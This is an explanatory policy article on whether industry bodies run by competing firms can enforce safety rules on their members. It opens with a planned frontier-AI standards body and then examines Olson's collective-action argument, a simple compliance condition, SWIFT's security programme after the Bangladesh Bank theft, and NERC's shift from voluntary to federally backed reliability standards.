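# Can industry bodies founded by competitors enforce safety standards on their own members?

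## What rivals need in order to enforce a rule on one another

Competing companies sometimes set up a shared organisation to write technical or safety rules for all of them, as banks, electricity companies, chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers have done. The companies that must obey the rules of such an industry body also pay for it and have at least some say in running it. The body enforces a rule when it detects that a member has broken it and imposes a penalty the member cannot refuse. Many industry bodies write rules, but their record of enforcing them on their own members is mixed.

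OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that polices US brokerage firms, but planned to do without government oversight. When Stan (2026) described the plan late that month in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

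### Writing, checking and punishing

Self-regulation involves at least three jobs: writing the standard, checking whether each company meets it, and punishing companies that do not. One organisation can do all three. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes FINRA and its predecessors as relying on the industry to develop rules, inspect firms, investigate suspected violations and discipline or even expel members, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

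In web security, different organisations write the rules, check compliance and punish violations. Websites prove their identity to a browser with digital certificates, which specialised companies issue. A forum of issuers and browser makers writes the rules for those certificates but does not punish anyone for breaking them. Outside auditors check the issuers, and each browser maker decides for itself which issuers to trust.

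Checking also varies in strength. Attestation, a member's formal statement that it meets the requirements, is at the weak end and may or may not come with an outside check. At the strong end, inspectors have the right to see the plant or the books. The tasks Stan lists for SAFA are setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. These tasks cover writing rules and preparing to check compliance, but not punishing violations.

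### Why a company may break a rule it wants

Every company in an industry can want a safety rule and still have a reason to break it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group achieves a common goal, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, but only those who contributed bear the burden. Olson argued that members of a large group will therefore not act in their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part.

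Small groups have better prospects. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $10 million and is worth $30 million to the industry, spread evenly. With two companies, each would get back $15 million if it paid for the measure alone, so one of them might. With ten, the company that paid would get back only $3 million, so it won't pay for it. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, added that a handful of large firms can also bargain, because each notices what the others do.

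That sounds encouraging for frontier AI, which has perhaps a dozen relevant companies, but Olson also warned that voluntary effort in small groups usually stops short of what would be best for the group. Competition makes this worse. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that an AI company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Anthropic, explaining why it had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

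Thomas proposes a body that every frontier developer must join, so that no company suffers for being careful. A common rule protects careful companies from rivals who would otherwise be free to be careless, but it also creates an incentive to cheat. If every other company spends two months testing, the one that skips the tests reaches the market first. Compulsory membership does not remove that incentive, so the body must also detect and punish cheating, which Thomas's proposal provides for.

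Rivals also have a shared interest in safety because outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so one firm's accident can hurt the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured this effect in the US chemical industry by tracking the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, an average accident took about 0.3 percent off the shares of other companies in the same line of business. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 percent. By comparison, the company responsible for an accident lost about 1.4 percent on average across the whole period. Once the industry had set up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, the loss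 to other companies became negligible.

The figure for the years before Bhopal is based on little data, with only about 4 percent of the observations coming from that period. Barnett and King also decline to say that share-price effects of this size drove companies to set up the programme. Still, executives at the time talked as though they shared a fate. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's safety body, who said of the companies licensed to run reactors that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

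A shared reputation gives companies a reason to found an industry body and to care how the other members behave, but it gives each company little reason to comply. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at a member company did less damage to the industry, but members were no better protected than non-members. A chemical company could therefore get the same benefit without joining or spending anything on the programme. In a survey of trade associations' environmental codes, Jennifer Nash similarly writes that firms benefit from an association's lobbying whether or not they join.

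### When a member complies

A simple condition captures the choice that a member faces. It complies when

c ≤ p·s + b

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the body detects a breach, s is the sanction, and b is the benefit that the body reserves for members who comply. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, recalled driving to an examination at Columbia University, running late, and having to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. Becker weighed the price of the car park against the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the fine, and parked on the street. (There was no ticket.)

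An invented software company belongs to an industry body that requires an outside safety test before each release. Complying costs the company $10 million, made up of $6 million for the test and $4 million in business it loses if it doesn't get to market before its rivals. The body catches half of all breaches and can impose a sanction worth $20 million. Members that comply also save $2 million on insurance. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the company does and what changes if the body catches only a quarter of breaches.

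| Situation | p | s | b | p·s + b | Complies when c = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Detection halved | 0.25 | 20 | 2 | 7 | No |
| Detection halved, sanction raised | 0.25 | 32 | 2 | 10 | Yes, barely |
| Detection as at the start, but the member can resign at a cost of 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | No |

Halving the chance of detection leads a compliant company to cheat, even though the rule and the penalty have not changed. A body with few inspectors can compensate by raising the penalty, in this case by 60 percent.

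The last row shows the problem voluntary bodies face. A company that can resign when it is caught will never pay more than it would lose by resigning. If the rulebook sets a fine of $20 million but a member would lose only $6 million by leaving, the effective sanction is $6 million. Here, a body has binding authority over a member if the member would lose more by ignoring the rule or leaving than by complying.

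The benefit b usually depends on detection too, because a company that cheats without getting caught can pass for compliant and collect the cheaper insurance along with everyone else. The right-hand side of the condition then becomes p·(s + b). Barnett and King make the related point that membership can serve as a mark of quality only if joining costs too much for poor performers and someone credible, usually an outside auditor, certifies compliance. Responsible Care had no outside certification in its early years. King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The programme's members cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. The condition would predict much the same result, since there was little checking or punishment and non-members shared the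 benefit.

This account assumes that companies act only on expected costs, which is a simplification. Managers follow some rules out of habit or conviction, and they misjudge their chances of getting caught. Sanctions are also limited by what a company has to lose, so if a breach could cause a catastrophe, a penalty imposed afterward may be far too small compared with the harm. A body that worries about such breaches has to catch them before they cause harm.

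### Whether the other members will punish

A sanction won't deter members who doubt that the body will use it. The people who decide whether to punish a member are often its competitors, and punishment harms them too. An expelled member stops paying dues and may sue, and other members may depend on it as a customer or trading partner. If outsiders judge the industry as a whole, announcing that one member is unsafe may also damage the reputation that the body exists to protect.

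So besides meeting the compliance condition, the body must be willing to impose s even when doing so costs the other members money or means losing a member. Suppose that in the worked example the body punishes only half of the breaches it detects because the board excuses the rest. This has the same effect on the company's calculation as halving detection, and the company stops complying.

Punishment is a collective good, so it tends to be scarce. Every member gains if the rule stays credible, but each would prefer that another member confront the offender. A breach is easier to notice in a body with three members, but expelling the offender might remove a third of the budget and much of the body's claim to represent the industry. FINRA, with more than 3,000 member firms, can bar one of them with little effect on either. Competitors who agree to shut out a rival may also violate antitrust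 law.

### Where a sanction can come from

Olson observed that large groups that stay organised for long have nearly always found a way to reward or punish members individually. Trade unions made membership a condition of employment. Professional associations control certification, referrals and insurance. Industry bodies have used a similar range of methods.

Loss of access is the most direct penalty. A gatekeeper controls something that companies need to do business. Banks need the SWIFT messaging network, brokers need registration with FINRA, and certificate issuers need a place on browsers' lists of trusted issuers. A company can't avoid the penalty by resigning, because it would lose the same access. Much depends on who the gatekeeper is, since a browser maker loses little by dropping an issuer, while a network that cuts off a bank loses a customer and may also lose an owner.

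A fine under statute is different because legislation lets the body, or a regulator behind it, take money from a company without its consent. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the grid, and FINRA both have this kind of power behind them. The law also makes membership or obedience compulsory, so a company cannot escape the rules by leaving the body, the option in the last row of the table.

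Insurance and peer pressure are milder, and the nuclear industry has used them together. An insurer can charge a plant more for a poor safety rating, and executives dislike having that rating read out in front of their peers. Thomas is sceptical about how much insurance can do by itself. The pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government backs them for larger losses. In cybersecurity, insurers took decades to improve security, mostly through basic precautions such as prompt software updates.

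The threat that a public regulator will act if the industry body does not can strengthen any of the other sanctions. Members have little to lose by letting an offender off when nobody is watching, but they have a reason to punish one if leniency is likely to bring in an outside regulator with stricter rules for everyone.

### How far the members compete

The cases that follow are SWIFT, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the internet standards bodies, the nuclear and chemical industries' programmes, and FINRA. Together they cover all of these sources of power, and each has a record long enough to show whether anyone used that power. They are not a random sample, because bodies that collapsed early or were announced but never became active left less to study. The cases can therefore show how enforcement works, but not how often industries achieve it.

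The members also differ in how much they compete. Thomas calls the brokers' market fiercely competitive. Banks compete for customers but need one another to send and receive payments. Certificate issuers sell nearly interchangeable products. Chemical companies compete within a product line but not across lines. Barnett and King found that an accident did the most harm to the nearest competitors, those with plants in the same line.

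Electric and nuclear utilities are the exception. Most U.S. utilities long held regional monopolies, and state commissions set their rates. A utility that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose households to a neighboring utility, and it could usually ask the commission for permission to charge customers for safety work. This has been less true since the late 1990s, when some states began opening power generation to competition.

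This difference affects how far the utilities' experience applies to other industries. In the worked example, $4 million of the $10 million cost of complying was lost business that depended on beating rivals to market. A regional monopolist has no such business to lose, so complying costs it $6 million. If the chance of detection is one in four, p·s + b is $7 million, which is enough to make the monopolist comply but not the company with competitors.

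## SWIFT: security rules for banks that depend on one messaging network

To send money abroad, a bank needs a reliable way to instruct another bank. Most use the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT), a Belgian cooperative that 239 banks founded in 1973 to replace telex. About 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories now use it, according to *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Goret and de Guzman, 2025), an overview by staff of Belgium's central bank.

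SWIFT carries messages between banks and holds no money. Suppose a bank in Dhaka wants to pay a company in Manila in dollars. It sends a SWIFT message to the New York bank where it keeps a dollar account, and the New York bank sends the money on from that account. The New York bank acts on the message because SWIFT's system confirms which bank sent it. Anyone who gains control of a bank's SWIFT terminal can therefore spend that bank's money, and receiving banks have to trust every sender to keep its terminal secure.

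### Owners and overseers

SWIFT's users own it. An applicant for shares must be in the same type of business as the existing shareholders, and the board decides whether it qualifies. SWIFT allots shares in proportion to what each member pays for messaging and redistributes them at least every three years. Each share carries one vote, so the heaviest users have the most votes. Board seats also long depended on shareholdings. The six countries whose members held the most shares could each propose two directors, the next ten could each propose one, and all the others together could propose up to three.

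A supervisory board of 15 was due to take over in October 2026, subject to regulators' approval. SWIFT's *Supervisory Board* (2026) lists eleven people who work for commercial banks, including Citi, HSBC and JPMorgan. The banks that must follow the security rules therefore control the body that writes them, and large banks have most of the control. This may make strict rules more likely, because large banks act on payment orders from many small ones and so have their own reasons to want those banks secure. Large banks can also more easily afford the precautions.

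The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), a set of rich countries, have jointly overseen SWIFT since 1998 because so many payment systems depend on it. SWIFT is not itself a payment system, so central banks do not regulate it as one. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. The overseers read board papers, security audits and incident reports, and then recommend changes. SWIFT describes their main instrument as "moral suasion", meaning persuasion rather than orders.

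Some outsiders thought persuasion was too weak. The IMF's *Belgium Encouraged to Continue Strengthening Oversight of Critical Payments Node* (2018) recommended that the National Bank of Belgium consider additional regulatory and supervisory powers. Van den Heuvel (2024), a Belgian member of parliament, introduced a bill to provide them, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*. It argued that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some financial infrastructure, though it did not name SWIFT as an example. The overseers wanted the law mainly as a backstop. Before the bill was introduced, the National Bank's head of SWIFT oversight wrote in Financial Forum that the overseers did not intend to change the content of their oversight fundamentally.

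The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies in full once the central bank formally designates SWIFT as systemically important. Vincent Versluys, who wrote the part on SWIFT in Goret and de Guzman's overview, expected this to happen during the year. Under the text passed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the central bank can inspect SWIFT's premises and set a deadline for fixing a problem. If SWIFT misses the deadline, the central bank can charge it up to €50,000 a day, to a maximum of €2.5 million, and can replace its managers. It can also fine SWIFT up to 10 percent of annual turnover for breaking the law. These powers apply to SWIFT itself and do not allow Belgium's central bank to punish a bank in another country for leaving its SWIFT terminal unprotected.

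### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Until 2016 SWIFT left that problem largely to the banks. Then thieves robbed Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, which kept part of its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US Justice Department's criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, was made public in 2018 and describes much of what happened.

The attack began about a year before the theft. In early 2015 someone posing as a job applicant emailed Bangladesh Bank employees a link to a supposed CV that carried malware. In May accomplices opened accounts under false names at a Manila branch of the Philippine bank RCBC. The intruders moved through Bangladesh Bank's network and by the end of January 2016 had reached the computers that connected the bank to SWIFT.

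On the night of Thursday, 4 February, as the bank's offices were closing for Bangladesh's Friday-Saturday weekend, the hackers used the bank's credentials to send the New York Fed 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. Their malware deleted traces of the orders from the bank's records and stopped a printer from producing the confirmations that staff would normally have read the next morning.

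The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. It held back the rest partly by luck, because the RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" was also part of the name of an unrelated shipping company on a US sanctions list. One of the five payments, $20 million for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, came back after a bank along the route noticed that "foundation" was misspelled as "fandation". The other four, worth $81 million, reached Manila. When staff in Dhaka worked out what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. By the time RCBC acted on the requests to stop payment, most of the money had left the accounts, much of it for casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover.

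The orders came from Bangladesh Bank's terminal with valid credentials, and SWIFT's network delivered them as it was supposed to. When SWIFT announced a new security programme that May, it said that the frauds had occurred in "customers' local environments" and that nobody had compromised its own network, software or core messaging services. FF News' *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift* reproduces the announcement. Bangladeshi police accused SWIFT's technicians of leaving weaknesses behind when they connected a new payment system at the bank, which SWIFT denied. The IMF later agreed with SWIFT that hackers had entered through end users and had not penetrated the core network.

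But the distinction did little to help a bank that received forged orders. If thieves could take over one member's terminal, other members had less reason to trust any message, however secure the network between them. SWIFT also knew little about how often this happened. Banco del Austro in Ecuador had lost about $12 million in a similar fraud in January 2015. SWIFT learned of it only the following year, after the bank sued Wells Fargo, which had carried out the orders.

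### The Customer Security Programme

SWIFT published its first security controls for users in April 2017, making 16 mandatory and 11 advisory. SWIFT's *Understand Controls* defines the mandatory ones as those every user must put in place to protect its SWIFT-related systems. One requires a bank to separate its SWIFT computers from the rest of its network, and another requires operators to log in with more than a password. Both address weaknesses that the thieves exploited in Dhaka, where they moved from office computers to the SWIFT terminal and then used stolen credentials.

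SWIFT has since tightened the rules mainly by making advisory controls mandatory. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte's *Swift CSP compliance*. The consultancy Elevate Consult notes that one of the latest controls to become mandatory covers the flow of data between SWIFT and a bank's back-office systems. This gradual approach gives banks time to budget for a control before SWIFT requires it, and lets SWIFT find out whether small banks can manage it.

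SWIFT first checked compliance by having users attest to it. Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards* explains that each user had to declare by 31 December 2017 how far it complied with the mandatory controls, but did not yet have to comply with all of them. A bank could therefore meet the deadline by admitting that its security fell short. SWIFT reported that 89 percent of its customers, accounting for more than 99 percent of messages on its main service, attested in time.

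The 11 percent of customers that had not even filled in the form by the deadline sent less than 1 percent of the messages. But the number of institutions is a better measure of this risk than the number of messages, because a thief doesn't need a busy bank. Bangladesh Bank was never one of the network's large users, and its terminal could still send orders for nearly a billion dollars in one night.

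Users must now attest between July and December every year, and new users must attest before they go live. Since 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic, SWIFT has also required an independent assessment to support each attestation. Deloitte notes that a bank may use internal assessors, external ones or a mixture, so its own audit department can do the work if it is separate from the people who run the systems. SWIFT can order a particular user to undergo an external assessment, which gives it some protection against lenient internal auditors.

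It is hard to tell how many banks comply today. SWIFT refers to "solid attestation and compliance rates" but gives no number. The last clear figure is from 2017, and it measured declarations. Detection has probably improved since then, because an assessor may catch failings that a bank would overlook or play down in its own declaration.

### What a bank risks by ignoring the rules

One penalty comes from other banks. According to Elevate Consult's *SWIFT CSP Framework*, the institutions a user does business with can see its attestation status and ask for the details. A bank that receives orders from a poorly protected partner can question large payments, lower the partner's limits or end the relationship. Each bank decides for itself, to protect its own money, so no board of competitors has to vote for punishment. How well this works depends on whether banks check the attestations and act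 on them, and a bank that earns good fees from a partner has a reason not to check closely.

The other penalty comes from governments. In *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, SWIFT reserves the right to report a user that has no valid attestation, does not meet the mandatory controls or skipped the independent assessment. It may also report a user that connects through a non-compliant service provider or fails to complete an external assessment that SWIFT ordered. The user's supervisor can see these failings in an online application that SWIFT updates in real time. SWIFT detects the failings and leaves any sanction to an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business.

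Supervisors vary in how much they do with such information, but some have punished banks for poor SWIFT security. In March 2019 the Reserve Bank of India fined 36 banks a total of 710 million rupees, about $10 million, for failures over SWIFT-related controls. It had set deadlines for those controls the year before, after staff at Punjab National Bank used SWIFT to send unauthorised guarantees. The Reserve Bank was enforcing its own instructions, and SWIFT's reports may have played no part. But the case shows that a supervisor can impose a penalty that SWIFT has been unwilling to impose.

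Reporting is a weak way to enforce the rules on a central bank such as Bangladesh Bank. A central bank usually supervises the commercial banks in its country and has no banking supervisor above it. SWIFT can report a careless commercial bank to the authorities, but it has hardly anyone to tell about a careless central bank. Pressure on the central bank then has to come from other central banks and from the banks that hold its reserves.

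SWIFT does not list disconnection among the consequences of failing to attest or comply. Gottfried Leibbrandt, its chief executive at the time of the theft, told the Financial Times in 2016 that SWIFT could suspend banks with weak security. No case of it doing so is publicly known. A quiet suspension is conceivable, since SWIFT does not publish what happens to individual users, but a bank that could not send or receive messages would find this hard to hide from its partners.

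SWIFT is reluctant to disconnect a bank because doing so stops its customers' payments, including wages and trade, and harms the banks on the other end, which are also SWIFT's owners. The penalty is so severe that the threat loses credibility. Suppose that fixing its security would cost a bank $2 million and losing SWIFT would cost it $500 million. If the bank thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that SWIFT will cut it off, its expected loss is only $500,000, and it will not pay for the repairs. If it sees an even chance of a supervisor's order that would cost it $5 million, its expected loss is $2.5 million, which is enough to make it pay.

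SWIFT is stricter with newcomers, which cannot start using the network until they have submitted a security attestation. A bank that has not yet joined has no payments on the network to disrupt, so refusing it does little harm to the other members.

Banks also have their own reason to comply, because a bank that neglects its terminal is the first to suffer, as Bangladesh did when the thieves took its money. A bank also gains little on its rivals by leaving its terminal unprotected, whereas a company that skips a safety test may reach the market months before its competitors. Relatively mild sanctions may be enough for SWIFT, since most of its members would want to do what it asks anyway, if less thoroughly.

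### Disconnection by order of governments

SWIFT has cut off banks for reasons other than security. In March 2012 the European Union (EU) prohibited financial messaging companies from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT, a Belgian company bound by EU law, disconnected the banks within days. Its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Most of the banks returned in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran.

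The EU used the same method after Russia invaded Ukraine. A regulation of March 2022 barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT from 12 March, and in June the EU added three more, including Sberbank, the country's largest. It also disconnected several Belarusian banks. Vermeulen (2023) reports that by the end of the year, messages to Russia on SWIFT's main service had fallen by 55 percent and messages from Russia by 60 percent. Those figures also reflect companies that stopped doing business with Russia for other reasons. SWIFT's total payment traffic still grew, only slightly more slowly than before, so the network evidently depended on these members much less than they depended on it.

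SWIFT has consistently said that it does not choose which banks to disconnect. When campaigners called on it in 2014 to disconnect Russian and Israeli banks, it replied that it would not make such decisions by itself in response to political pressure, and that sanctions were a matter for governments. This position protects SWIFT's business as well as its neutrality. Banks in rival countries share the network because none expects the others to vote it out. If SWIFT chose which banks to disconnect, they would have a strong reason to build an alternative.

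In March 2017 SWIFT disconnected the last North Korean banks on its network, saying that they no longer met its membership criteria but not which criteria they had failed. In November 2018 it suspended a number of Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions and threatened SWIFT with penalties if it kept serving them. EU law did not require the suspension, and the EU had told European companies not to comply with the American measures. SWIFT said it was acting in the interest of the stability of the financial system. SWIFT made both decisions under heavy political pressure, and neither concerned its security controls. Still, they are strong evidence that it can exclude a member without a direct order from Brussels.

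### Whether SWIFT may shut a bank out

European competition law gives SWIFT one reason to use that power sparingly. In the 1990s the French post office, La Poste, which ran a large retail banking business, applied to join SWIFT. SWIFT turned La Poste down because it did not meet the membership criteria, and La Poste complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

The Commission sided with La Poste. In 1997 it objected that SWIFT was abusing a dominant position, since no other network could connect a bank to institutions anywhere in the world. A bank without access to SWIFT was in effect shut out of the market for international transfers. The Commission treated the network as an essential facility, which is something competitors need in order to compete at all and cannot reasonably duplicate. SWIFT then changed its rules and promised to admit any institution that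 met the criteria European central bankers had set for joining domestic payment systems. The Commission suspended its case, and no court ruled on the argument.

La Poste competed for deposits with the French banks that already belonged to SWIFT, and those banks helped to govern the network that turned it away. SWIFT may well have applied its criteria in good faith. From the outside, though, nobody can easily distinguish a rule that protects the network from one that protects its members against a new competitor. The same suspicion would arise if a board of bankers disconnected a rival for weak security. (American law on group boycotts raises a related problem.)

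Belgium's new law protects access to systemically important messaging providers and also requires them to enforce their criteria on users. Under the text before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, a provider must publish non-discriminatory criteria for using its services, justify them by the security and efficiency of the service, and restrict access as little as possible. If it refuses an applicant, it must give written reasons based on a risk analysis. It must also check continuously that its users meet the criteria, and have public procedures for suspending those that no longer do or for ending their service in an orderly way.

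SWIFT therefore has a stronger legal basis for disconnecting an insecure bank than it had before 2026, provided that it includes the security controls in its published criteria. It would probably also have to explain why a milder step, such as a report to the bank's supervisor, was not enough. Unlike a browser maker that drops a certificate issuer, SWIFT would be disconnecting a part-owner, and a regulator can now fine it for excluding a bank too readily or for failing to monitor its users.

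## NERC: from voluntary reliability rules to fines backed by federal law

SWIFT relies on other banks and on supervisors to punish a bank with poor security. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the rules for running the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, can fine a US company that breaks them. It gained that power in 2007. For nearly four decades before that, companies could choose whether to follow its rules, so it is possible to compare the same industry with and without sanctions.

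Electricity companies depend on one another even more closely than banks do. Generators must produce power at the moment customers use it, and the power flows along every available path. When a line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and fail too, so one company's mistake can black out customers several states away. The main safeguard is to run the grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, NERC's policy gave operators at most 30 minutes to return the system to normal limits and have it ready for another failure.

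### Rules without penalties

In November 1965 a fault in Ontario cut off power to about 30 million people there and in the north-eastern United States. Congress then considered a law giving federal regulators authority over reliability. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, which made such a law look less necessary, and Congress did not pass one.

NERC's members were regional councils of electricity companies, ten of them by 2003, which paid for it and adapted its standards to local conditions. It had no power to fine anyone. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of the companies involved. (Nuclear operators later built a system of peer reviews on similar motives.)

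These motives had some effect while most utilities were regional monopolies, since a utility that neglected its lines might need emergency power from the neighbour it had endangered. Power generation began opening to competition in the 1990s. Companies that had helped each other could now be rivals, and some new companies owned no lines and had no neighbours to answer to. By 2004, the task force wrote, people in the industry generally recognised that voluntary compliance was no longer adequate.

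After two large outages in the western states in 1996, many utilities there signed contracts that let their regional council fine them for breaking certain rules. The contracts bound only the companies that signed them. NERC wanted a federal law that would bind everyone, but several bills failed in Congress.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the computer alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 15:05 one of its main transmission lines sagged into a tree and shut down without the operators realising. Two more lines hit trees over the next 40 minutes, and their load moved to smaller lines, which began to fail as well. At 16:05 another major line shut down, and within minutes the failure spread across the north-east. It cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, some of them for four days. The task force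 that investigated the blackout put the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The task force and NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, both concluded that several companies had violated NERC's operating policies. The task force found that FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line. It did not warn its neighbours that it was in trouble, and its operators lacked adequate training for emergencies. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was supposed to monitor the wider region, was using out-of-date information and did not alert other coordinators in time.

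The wider collapse began an hour after the first line was lost. The company subject to the 30-minute rule did not follow it. Doing so would have required its operators to cut power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron, but it might well have protected everyone else, so the rule was reasonable.

NERC could investigate and publish its findings, but it could not fine FirstEnergy for any of this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, had no mandatory reliability rules to enforce either. In December 2003 it ordered FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of the local grid, according to *Power Blackout*, FERC's chronology of its response.

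The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was that governments make reliability rules mandatory and attach substantial penalties. The task force said the industry's disregard of the rules had contributed "significantly" to the blackout, according to NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS*, but it found some of NERC's policies too vague to apply consistently. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) notes that it also called for funding that would make NERC and the regional councils independent of the companies they oversaw.

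### What Congress changed

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act on 8 August 2005, under which FERC certifies one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009 after the aluminium company Alcoa challenged it. Under a note in the U.S. Code, the organisation is not part of the federal government, although its power to punish comes from federal law. FINRA's similar position in the brokerage industry raises constitutional questions about how much power a private regulator may have.

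The law covers every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system, including government-owned utilities and cooperatives that FERC does not otherwise regulate. The U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014) defines that system as the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, excluding local distribution. NERC registers any company that meets certain criteria, whether or not the company wants to join, and the company can escape the rules only by giving up the business that made it subject to them.

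Section 215 also weakened the companies' control over their regulator. It requires the regulator to be independent of them, while giving them fair representation in choosing directors and a balanced say in its committees. Independent trustees govern NERC, and FERC approves its budget. The money comes from compulsory charges that electricity users ultimately pay, so a utility cannot threaten to withhold its dues. NERC is therefore no longer purely an industry body, but companies still have a large role in writing its rules.

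FERC began by reviewing 107 standards that NERC had written or adapted from its voluntary policies. It approved 83 of them and asked for improvements to 56 of those. The approved standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007. The maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to about $1.58 million by 2025.

### How a standard becomes law

A recent rule on protecting power plants from freezing, EOP-012-3, went through nearly every stage of the process, including two defeats. It began in June 2024, when FERC approved the previous version but ordered NERC to fix several weaknesses within nine months, including an ambiguous exemption for plants that could not install freeze protection.

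Under NERC's usual procedure, a committee authorises the work and appoints a drafting team, mostly industry specialists. The team publishes a draft, collects comments and puts it to a vote. Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and regulators. A group of related companies gets one vote in each segment it belongs to. NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) sets out this rule for a later ballot. A large utility that owns lines and power plants, serves households and trades electricity can therefore vote in four segments.

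NERC's voting rules have long weighted the segments so that the most numerous kind of company cannot outvote everyone else. The approval score is

A = Σ(wᵢ · yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where yᵢ is the share of yes votes among the yes and no votes in segment i, and wᵢ is that segment's weight. A segment has a weight of 1 if at least ten of its members vote, and 0.1 per voter if fewer do. A standard passes if A is at least two-thirds and at least three-quarters of the registered voters take part. If five full segments vote 80 percent in favour and three vote 40 percent in favour, the score is 5.2 divided by 8, or 65 percent, and the standard fails. A few segments that dislike a rule can thus block it even when most of the others strongly support it.

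Two drafts of the freezing standard failed in this way. In January 2025 NERC's board invoked Section 321 of its rules, a special power to act when industry voters do not approve a standard that FERC has ordered. Members of the standards committee and the drafting team then wrote a new version with NERC's staff. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reports that the board voted to send it to FERC without a successful ballot. NERC filed the standard that April, and its announcement still described it as "the result of significant industry collaboration" (NERC, 2025).

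NERC adopted Section 321 because FERC objected in 2010 that industry voters could block a standard FERC had ordered. NERC's board first used the power in August 2024, for a rule on how wind and solar farms behave during disturbances. For most of the years between, drafting teams had to find a version that industry would accept, knowing that the board could override a no vote but never had. A weaker rule may pass a ballot more easily than a strict one, so the number of failed ballots may understate the industry's influence.

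FERC makes the final decision on each standard. It approves the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest, and otherwise sends it back. It can order NERC to write a standard on a given subject by a set date, but it cannot write one itself. People who run power plants and control rooms therefore do the technical work, and FERC has to negotiate details with the organisation it supervises. FERC often approves an imperfect rule while ordering improvements, so that some requirement is in force during the redrafting. In September 2025 it approved the new freezing standard, effective 1 October, and ordered NERC to report every two years on how some of its provisions were working.

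### How NERC punishes a violation

NERC delegates most of the checking to six regional entities, the successors of the old councils. They audit companies on a schedule, do spot checks and investigate complaints, but companies report most violations themselves. Self-reporting usually reduces the penalty, and a company that hides a violation risks an auditor finding it later.

The regional entity assesses how dangerous the violation was, checks that the company is fixing it and usually negotiates a settlement. If the settlement includes a fine, NERC reviews it and files a notice of penalty with FERC. The fine takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it or the company appeals. FERC can also bring its own case. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, it investigated jointly with NERC, and Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million.

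In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a company for 127 violations of its security standards, its largest penalty up to then. The regional entities rated 13 of the violations as serious and 62 as moderate. They found that the violations together had put the grid at serious risk, and attributed many of them to managers who had given security too little attention. The settlement also required the company to improve its security programme. FERC did not seek a further review, and the penalty took effect.

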